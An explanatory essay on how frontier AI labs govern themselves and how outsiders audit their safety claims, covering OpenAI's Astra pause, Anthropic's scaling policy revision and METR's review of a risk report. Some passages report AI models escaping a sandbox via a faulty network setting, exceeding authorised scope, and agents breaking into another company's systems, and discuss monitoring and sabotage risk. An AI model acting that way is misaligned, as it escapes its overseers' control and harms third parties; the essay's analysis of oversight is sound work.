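# Self-governance and external oversight of AI labs: who checks the safety claims that labs make about themselves

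## What do self-governance and external oversight mean for an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on such companies, counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The labs sell access to their models and also use them in-house ("internal deployment"), often before any public release. The labs' safety policies focus on catastrophic dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control.

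Much of what the public knows about those dangers comes from documents that the labs write. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the lab will do when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a model, giving its tests and safety findings. In a risk report, a lab argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. System cards and risk reports are both forms of self-reporting, because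 the lab supplies the information that others use to judge it.

Self-governance means that a company sets its own safety rules, applies them and judges whether it has kept them. Under external oversight, someone the company does not control sets the rules, checks compliance or imposes consequences. A lab can have a good deal of both. Even keen advocates of outside audits, such as Brundage and colleagues, want audits to supplement a company's internal safety work rather than replace it.

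### The information problem

Outsiders need information that an AI lab holds to judge whether it is managing its risks, and the lab has an interest in what they conclude. Most disputes about AI oversight stem from these two conditions.

Homewood and colleagues place the information gap between the people who carry out a safety framework and essentially everyone else, both inside the company (senior managers, the board and employees on other projects) and outside it (customers, rival labs and governments). An executive who assures the public that the company followed its framework may therefore be repeating what others told her.

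More publication would narrow the gap but not close it, because labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to build a weapon, since those details could help that person. An earlier paper, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), also lists commercial secrets and personal information, and says the problem arises when such concerns give a developer a motive to evade scrutiny. Outsiders cannot tell justified secrecy from evasion. From public documents, they can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds under other conditions, or whether the lab softened or left out a bad finding.

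The lab that decides whether a model is too risky to release also gains commercially from releasing it, and usually gains more by releasing it sooner. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest. They point to pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time.

People inside a lab have access to its models, but they lack credibility because they have a stake in what a safety check finds. Outsiders may be credible, but as of December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models could see only what an ordinary user sees, and a select few had early or privileged access. Much of external oversight consists of attempts to give some of the insiders' access to people with less of a stake.

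### Five jobs

Accountability for safety involves five jobs. Someone writes the rule, for instance that a model above a certain capability threshold must have certain safeguards. Someone does the safety work, which includes running the tests, building the safeguards and protecting the model from theft. Someone checks that work against the rule, and someone reports the result to people who were not involved. If the result is bad, someone imposes a consequence, such as a fine, a delayed release or a lost contract.

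The table shows who does each job under four simplified arrangements.

| Job | Pure self-governance | Voluntary outside review | Required audit | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Lab | Lab | Lab, legislature or standards body | Legislature or regulator |
| Doing the work | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Checking it | Lab | Assessor the lab chooses | Auditor who meets legal conditions | Regulator |
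| Reporting the result | Lab | Lab and assessor, on terms they agree | Auditor and lab, on terms the law sets | Regulator and lab |
| Imposing a consequence | Lab's managers or board | Lab's managers or board | State | State |

The lab does the safety work itself in every column, so the argument is about who does the other four jobs. In a voluntary outside review, the lab hands over the checking and perhaps part of the reporting, but it still decides what follows from a bad result. Homewood and colleagues set out a range of options for companies that want such a review. At the "minimalist" end, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place and delays nothing because of it. At the "comprehensive" end, it publishes a summary of the findings and holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas.

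Who sets the standard for a lab matters as much as who checks whether the lab meets it. If a lab claims only that it thought about safety before release, an auditor can confirm the claim, but the public learns almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues use a case like this to argue that auditors should measure companies against outside standards as well as their own statements. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and companies face consequences for failing.

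Real arrangements mix self-governance with external oversight. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A public body did the checking, but it depended on the developers' cooperation. A 2026 US executive order similarly allows certain developers to volunteer limited government access to a model for a short period before release. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) objects that this kind of review lets government and industry exchange information, whereas accountability also needs standards, independent evaluation and some way of comparing conduct with commitments. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for industry and so has a stake in the answer, but the distinction is sound, because a government tester can find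 a fault without having the power to make anyone fix it.

Pure self-governance doesn't exist in practice either, at least in the United States. A lab that invites no outside reviewers is still subject to general consumer-protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission has used to bring cases over unsupported claims about AI products.

Brundage and colleagues argue against giving all four disputed jobs to the state, because most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, the technology changes faster than agencies do, and one institution should not hold so much power over AI. They also think a purely private system would be inadequate. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, with government setting minimum standards for the auditors and punishing negligent ones. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research,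 so a reader may want to discount their preference a little, although it is difficult to find enough expert inspectors.

### Who assesses, and what they assess

Assessors are usually labelled first-party, second-party or third-party, though writers disagree about where the lines fall. In a first-party assessment, a company examines itself, as when a lab's own safety team tests a model before launch. In the convention that *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows, a second-party assessment comes from the other party to a contract, such as a public agency that is buying an AI product and wants to check it for bias. A third-party assessment, in the same convention, comes from an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose.

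*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) instead classes any contractor of the developer as a second party, including large accountancy firms. Only an organisation with no contract with the developer is a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction, but calls outsiders hired by the company "external" auditors and uses "third-party" for those it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits.

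Some authors would therefore call a firm that a lab pays to review its safety framework a third party, while others would call it a second party. Writing on frontier AI generally uses "third party" broadly, for any organisation outside the lab that tests its models or reviews its practices. Homewood and colleagues, for example, apply the term to accountancy firms, law firms and specialist evaluators that a lab might commission. Readers so cannot tell from the phrase "third-party tested" who chose the tester, who paid, or who could withhold the findings. Raji and colleagues advise examining these arrangements rather than relying on the labels, and they warn that a company that controls publication can distort even a hired consultant's work.

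Assessors also do different kinds of work, most commonly testing a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does. Such a test can show that, under the test conditions, a model has a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive. It reveals little about the company, and its results soon go out of date because labs often update their systems without inviting the testers back.

Reviewing a company's argument is closer to refereeing a scientific paper. The reviewer checks whether the evidence in the lab's risk report supports its conclusion. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage in this way. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first frontier AI audits, though at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

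In an audit of practices the object is the organisation. An audit, in the sense that matters here, is an outside check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. The auditor may read internal records, interview staff and inspect security systems. Homewood and colleagues separate two things such a check could establish. A compliance review asks whether the company follows its own framework; an adequacy review asks whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, are good enough to contain the risk. A lab with an undemanding framework could pass the compliance review easily and fail the other. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. (Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for these voluntary checks and keep "audit" for more formal ones, typically against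 legal duties. Brundage and colleagues call both audits.)

An incident investigation starts from something that has gone wrong and works back to the causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for instance, has analysed crashes of self-driving cars. Unlike a tester looking for unknown faults, an investigator has a specific event to explain, but begins work only after the harm or near miss.

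Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. A model may do well in every safety test while the lab's security is so poor that a thief could copy it, and a careful investigation of one accident does not show that the lab's framework is adequate.

### From voluntary commitments to law

Governments first asked labs for voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a bridge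 to government action. Four developers agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park in England to open their models to testing before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The next month, at Seoul, 16 companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework, define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Brundage and colleagues call compliance with voluntary commitments uneven. State legislatures have since made some of these commitments legal requirements. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by the lawyer Tam, describes a California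 law in effect since January 2026 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. Several federal bills have yet to pass, and the federal government has mostly kept to voluntary measures, including an accord that six companies signed in September 2026. In early December the signatories promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing against them, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading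 AI Safety Standards* (2026). The present California law leaves labs to write their own safety standards, and they will lose sole control over them if legislators adopt the recommendations.

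## How do AI labs govern themselves?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the parts that many safety frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, some form of accountability and a procedure for changing the policy. OpenAI's decision about a model called Astra, in August and September 2026, is a useful example of how these parts work in practice because the company published several accounts of it during the process.

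### One decision, from training to release

The rules for Astra came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy that dates from late 2023. OpenAI uses it to track dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for them, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the Critical level needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

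OpenAI's staff were testing Astra well before its release. In the first days of August they found that it had improved sharply at programming and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August they concluded that they could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability, and the company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof, OpenAI required monitoring from 7 August whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, which are software that lets a model act, for instance by running code.

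OpenAI then needed stronger safeguards for the model. Its framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further protections, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and many other Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to better-isolated systems.

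Before OpenAI releases a model, its staff report on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The group has no veto, and under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. By OpenAI's definition, this means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had by then restarted its largest run, and it began releasing Astra two days later under stronger safeguards. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, as Critical, but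 gave it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Labs therefore have several options between releasing a dangerous model to everyone and shelving it.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

OpenAI's leadership answers to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can demand information and review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Under the terms on which California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the committee can also halt a release even if the framework would permit it.

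Directors can formally stop a launch against management's wishes, but outsiders have little evidence of how they use that power. OpenAI's long statement on the August pause mentions neither the committee nor the Safety Advisory Group, so readers can't tell whether either was involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safety reviews at the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. It provides that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review, but doesn't specify when it must.

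At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give explicit approval if "marginal risk" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. A marginal-risk argument holds that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring this extra approval is sensible, since companies in a crowded market could use such an argument to excuse almost any release.

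The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to elect directors, so it influences who runs the company, but it has no direct vote on a model except in the marginal-risk cases. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is less clear. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's framework on what happens when a model reaches an "alert threshold", a test result that serves as an early warning. The response plan goes for review and approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. All three are internal to Google, and the wording doesn't specify which of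 them must approve the plan. The passage also doesn't mention a body like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust.

### Rules under revision

OpenAI has been promising to replace its framework since August 2026, when it told reporters that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds mostly drafted in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

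The November account describes many of the new practices, but the latest published version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be the one from April 2025. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. (A later section deals with the laws that make frameworks binding.) For several months, then, OpenAI has worked under stricter practices than its main published policy contains. That is better than falling short of the policy, but an outside reviewer would have no settled text to check compliance against.

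Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions tied each capability threshold to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model crossed a threshold before the protections were ready, the policy implied that Anthropic would stop, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 drops that pledge. In his critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic now promises to hold back only while it is in the lead, and to at least match its competitors' safeguards if those are strong. The policy's table of cases omits the one he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards.

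The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. It also relies on two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals with target dates for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. For example, Anthropic aims to have world-class internal red-teaming by January 2027, with its own staff attacking its systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic calls these goals rather than commitments and can revise them, though it promises to try not to make them less ambitious.

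Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months with its evidence, its threat models and a review of its past decisions. The first was 104 pages long. Between reports, the company must explain what has changed whenever it releases a new model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model makes an update to the report necessary. The policy requires external review only in certain circumstances. Beyond those, Anthropic says it will work towards comprehensive public review.

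Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also removed cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers, although OpenAI and Google both treat cyber ability as a core test. Six months later, OpenAI's first safety pause was triggered partly by its cyber threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, and it can still act on cyber risk, but its rules no longer include a threshold that would force it to make a decision.

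### The dispute over Anthropic's pledge

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3 at Anthropic and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity. He argues that a unilateral pause was never a core aim. He and his colleagues wanted to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for companies whose rivals raced ahead. Karnofsky accepts, though, that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

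Karnofsky's best evidence for the old policy is how Anthropic developed its ASL-3 protections, which is also his starting point for changing the policy. The protections were meant to stop people from tricking a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the filters that block such requests largely because the policy pressed them to. Many departments then had to cooperate. Engineers built the filters into the products, other staff handled complaints about blocked harmless requests, and Anthropic had to get partner companies that sold access to its models to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the policy, although he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

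Most people took the next level, ASL-4, to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with much the same effect. Staff could gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the threshold was far off. He also reports that the prospect of such a halt distorted the company's assessment of risk. This is a serious criticism of rigid thresholds, because the people assessing danger have a reason not to find it if doing so would shut down the business.

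Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone else to stop. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high either. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it switched on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused because of evidence like that would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

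Mowshowitz replies that outsiders valued the levels because they constrained Anthropic, or at least obliged it to admit when it broke its word. Some people relied on that when making important decisions. Under version 3, the test is whether there is a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He points out that even readers who trust Anthropic with that judgement may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI with it. He also fears that a company that no longer plans for a pause will lose the practical ability to carry one out. He concedes that handing the decision to government is also dangerous, because officials could use a veto over releases as leverage for other ends.

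Karnofsky argues persuasively that the old rule had become a bad one for Anthropic to follow alone, but the episode still counts against relying on such rules. The policy worked when compliance meant hard work and some annoyed customers, but Anthropic changed it once compliance seemed likely to mean years of delay, before any such delay was required. The company may have been right to change the policy, but it didn't need anyone outside to agree.

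### Safety teams as a control

A safety team can restrain the rest of a company only if it has resources, someone senior to report to, and the power to stop something. The best-known example of a team without these is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that the company had put products ahead of safety. The team was a research group with no say over releases, and management decided how much of the promised computing power it received.

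OpenAI's safety staff have more concrete powers in 2026, at least over research. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a model in a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November account. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that needed to run the monitored models.

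Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that researchers would be unable to proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Her title covers both research and safety, which may make a stop easier to enforce but also means that the executive who orders a delay has to answer for the delayed work.

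Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer works across departments. Karnofsky, who advised the officer, says the role involves meeting regularly with many teams and taking part in the many decisions that could weaken the ASL-3 protections. Mowshowitz cites the objection that, whatever a risk report contains, the officer and the chief executive can still decide as they like, except where the board or the Trust has a veto. He would also give some of the technical staff a veto.

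At both companies, the safety staff work for the management they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees in October 2026, and a later section covers that dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their protest to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety.

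### An auditor inside the company

Directors who review a release rely largely on executives for information. Jonas Schuett's paper *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first published in 2023, proposes that labs set up a team of internal auditors, as banks and other large companies often do. The head of such a team reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to senior management.

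Schuett builds on an approach that divides responsibility for risk into three "lines". At an AI lab, the researchers and engineers who build a model and manage its risks day to day would form the first line. Specialist risk and safety staff, who advise and challenge them, would form the second. Internal audit, the third, examines whether the other two are working. Internal auditors might check whether tests of a model took place when the framework required them, whether anyone followed up a worrying result, and whether the board's summary matched the records. They wouldn't need to repeat every test. Schuett suggests that employees could also take concerns to internal auditors.

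An internal audit team might look for gaps like the one OpenAI admitted in August. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. An internal auditor with a list of every such run could have reported the gap to the board earlier, although the board might not have acted.

Schuett acknowledges that the proposal has limits. Audits slow people down, managers can win the auditors over, and auditors can only report bad practices they can recognise. An internal auditor is still an employee. The arrangement would give directors a source of information that management doesn't control, but the public would learn only what the directors chose to pass on.

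### The case for self-governance, and the reply

Defenders of self-governance can point to decisions in 2026 that delayed the labs' work and probably cost them money. Fortune describes OpenAI's August pause as the first time the company had stopped any part of its development over safety concerns. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*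 (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

These decisions show what insiders can do that outsiders currently mostly can't. OpenAI's staff saw Astra's test results within days, understood them, and changed the rules for using the model almost at once. Few legislators would have thought of a rule about paging three teams and stopping a job after 30 minutes. OpenAI could also revise its approach as soon as it learned that its monitoring had gaps. Karnofsky argues more generally that people should judge each revision on its merits and not treat every change as a betrayal.

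The evidence for restraint is real but has a large gap. In July 2026, before the first pause, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated as Critical, was not involved. The models that did the damage were therefore rated below Critical, the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, a critic had already expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber". Despite its expertise and access, OpenAI did not fix the rule before the accident, and its speed was impressive mainly afterwards.

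OpenAI can also loosen its rules as quickly as it tightens them. According to The Decoder, the 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. OpenAI would also judge whether that condition is met. The pauses lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of what a lab would do if safety required it to stop for a year. The only case that comes close is Anthropic's ASL-4 rule, which the company dropped.

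Outsiders know about most of these decisions because the labs chose to describe them. OpenAI supplied the length of its pauses and the reasons for them. Anthropic says that its six-week delay had nothing to do with any safety incident, but the public cannot check whether it was a precaution, a convenient gap in the schedule or some of each. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI had 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these allegations yet, and until someone independent examines the records, readers have only the accounts of OpenAI and its opponent in the lawsuit.

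Labs also have difficulty checking one another's claims. OpenAI has published figures on its models' progress to help establish a common industry measure, but it calculated them with internal code, and InfoCom reports that third parties can't verify them. OpenAI now wants shared standards so that more cautious labs don't lose ground to less cautious ones. It cites its own pause as an example of the choices it must make without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards.

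## What can a reader learn from a lab's own safety report?

Labs publish most of their safety findings in system cards and risk reports. A system card usually covers one model, though in June 2026 Anthropic published one for two closely related models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That card describes tests of the models' hacking ability, attempts by staff and outsiders to get past the safeguards, and behaviour in ordinary use, such as how often the models refuse harmless requests. It also includes unflattering findings, such as that the models' responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects.

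A risk report covers the whole company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the company's new policy, assesses all of Anthropic's models together, including any that it ran only in-house. For each of four dangers, the report explains how AI could cause the harm, what the models could do, what protections Anthropic had, and how high the company judged the remaining risk. Anthropic made that last judgement twice, once for the marginal risk from its own models and once for the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

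In its report, Anthropic rated the risk from AI that speeds up research as "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by its models and of help with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk of help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Outsiders can check only some of the evidence for these ratings.

### What outsiders can check

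Once a model is on sale, anyone with the money and skill can repeat some of the lab's tests. They can run the same public benchmark, or write their own harmless requests and count how many the model refuses. Their results may differ a little because the lab used different settings, but outsiders would probably notice a large exaggeration.

For other tests, outsiders can check only the reasoning. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude without its safeguards scored 63% on average, give or take 13 points, and those who had only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic gives the ratio as 2.53, which is below its threshold of 2.8. Outsiders can't repeat the trial, because Anthropic doesn't offer the public a Claude without safeguards. But they can see that Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 4 and not on the newer Opus 4.6,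 which the report is mostly about. They can also work out that at the top of the margin of error the ratio would be about 3, which is over the threshold, so the finding is less certain than the ratio alone would lead a reader to think. This made little practical difference, because Anthropic already had its stronger safeguards on both models.

Sometimes even the reasoning depends on facts that only the lab has. Anthropic's August report contains a long argument that its models are unlikely to be secretly working against it. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He could challenge its logic, such as the assumption that ruling out eight specific routes to disaster also rules out any unlisted ones. But he found many of the claims hard for an outsider to evaluate, especially those about how Anthropic trains its models.

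Readers of a lab's safety report have to trust that the safeguards it describes are actually running. In February Anthropic's report listed real-time filters among the protections on its more capable models. In August the company disclosed a gap that readers could not have found from that report. Its filters against biological weapons had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

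A small imprecision can also mislead. In April 2026 Anthropic published a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it corrected several passages, according to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). One correction clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the company's monitoring system. Anthropic deserves credit for making the correction and listing it openly, but until then readers could not tell that the test was narrower than it sounded.

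The disclosure about the filters is also a good argument for having risk reports. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them until the August report, which changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He adds the condition that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst of it, and readers can't tell from the report whether it is.

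### A survey of 16 employees

The February report's section on automated research is only five pages long, and the non-profit METR has published a detailed review of it. Together, the two documents show how much one sentence in a risk report can leave unstated.

Anthropic worries that AI could take over research and development and make some technologies advance very fast, which could upset the balance of power between countries or let AI systems with dangerous goals do enormous harm. It argued in three steps that the risk was very low. First, Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to fully automating AI research. Second, AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, so the model was not close to automating those either. Third, if a model can't fully automate research, the risk is low for now.

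The first step needed evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do, and Anthropic offered five pieces.

| Evidence | What Anthropic reported | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems | The model solved 21.24 of 45 hard problems on average | Repeat the test |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks | Check the reasoning |
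| Second internal set of research tasks | 0.613, where a score under 0.6 would have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher | Check the reasoning |
| Estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving | Fairly steady progress, with low confidence | Take Anthropic's word |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | No participant thought the model met the threshold | Question the method, and take Anthropic's word for the answers |

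The two internal tests were no longer useful for ruling anything out. The model had scored near the maximum on the first, and on the second it had passed the line that the test's designer had set by judgement. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its policy log that month that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The conclusion therefore depended mostly on the survey.

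Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). Staff pointed to weaknesses, such as that the model couldn't manage an ambiguous task over a week and didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities. Anthropic summed up the answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

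At first, eleven people chose the lowest option on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short, on the grounds that the person "was clearly answering something different".

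Anthropic had mentioned the five initial answers in the system card for Opus 4.6, though not in the risk report, so a diligent reader could have found them. The missing answer came out only in Anthropic's correspondence with METR.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rates each objection as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue casts meaningful doubt on a claim but leaves the main conclusion standing. METR found several significant issues and no critical ones.

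METR's simplest objection is that the lowest option on the form, "Less than 50%", covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have written the same sentence. Such an answer can't support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

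METR also doubts that employees can judge such things well, particularly how much someone could get out of a model that they have not used for long. It bases this doubt partly on its own randomised trial in 2025, in which programmers thought that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. That is a good reason to distrust opinion surveys about AI, but the programmers overrated AI, so the trial doesn't suggest that Anthropic's staff underestimated the model.

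METR raised two further objections that would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early indicator of automation in other fields. METR thinks the assumption is probably right but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in several sciences. Second, Anthropic's argument dealt only with full automation, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without automating all of it. The danger Anthropic describes could still arise if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. The median survey respondent estimated that the model had raised productivity by 100%, a possible sign of such a speedup, although METR's doubts about self-assessment apply to that figure too.

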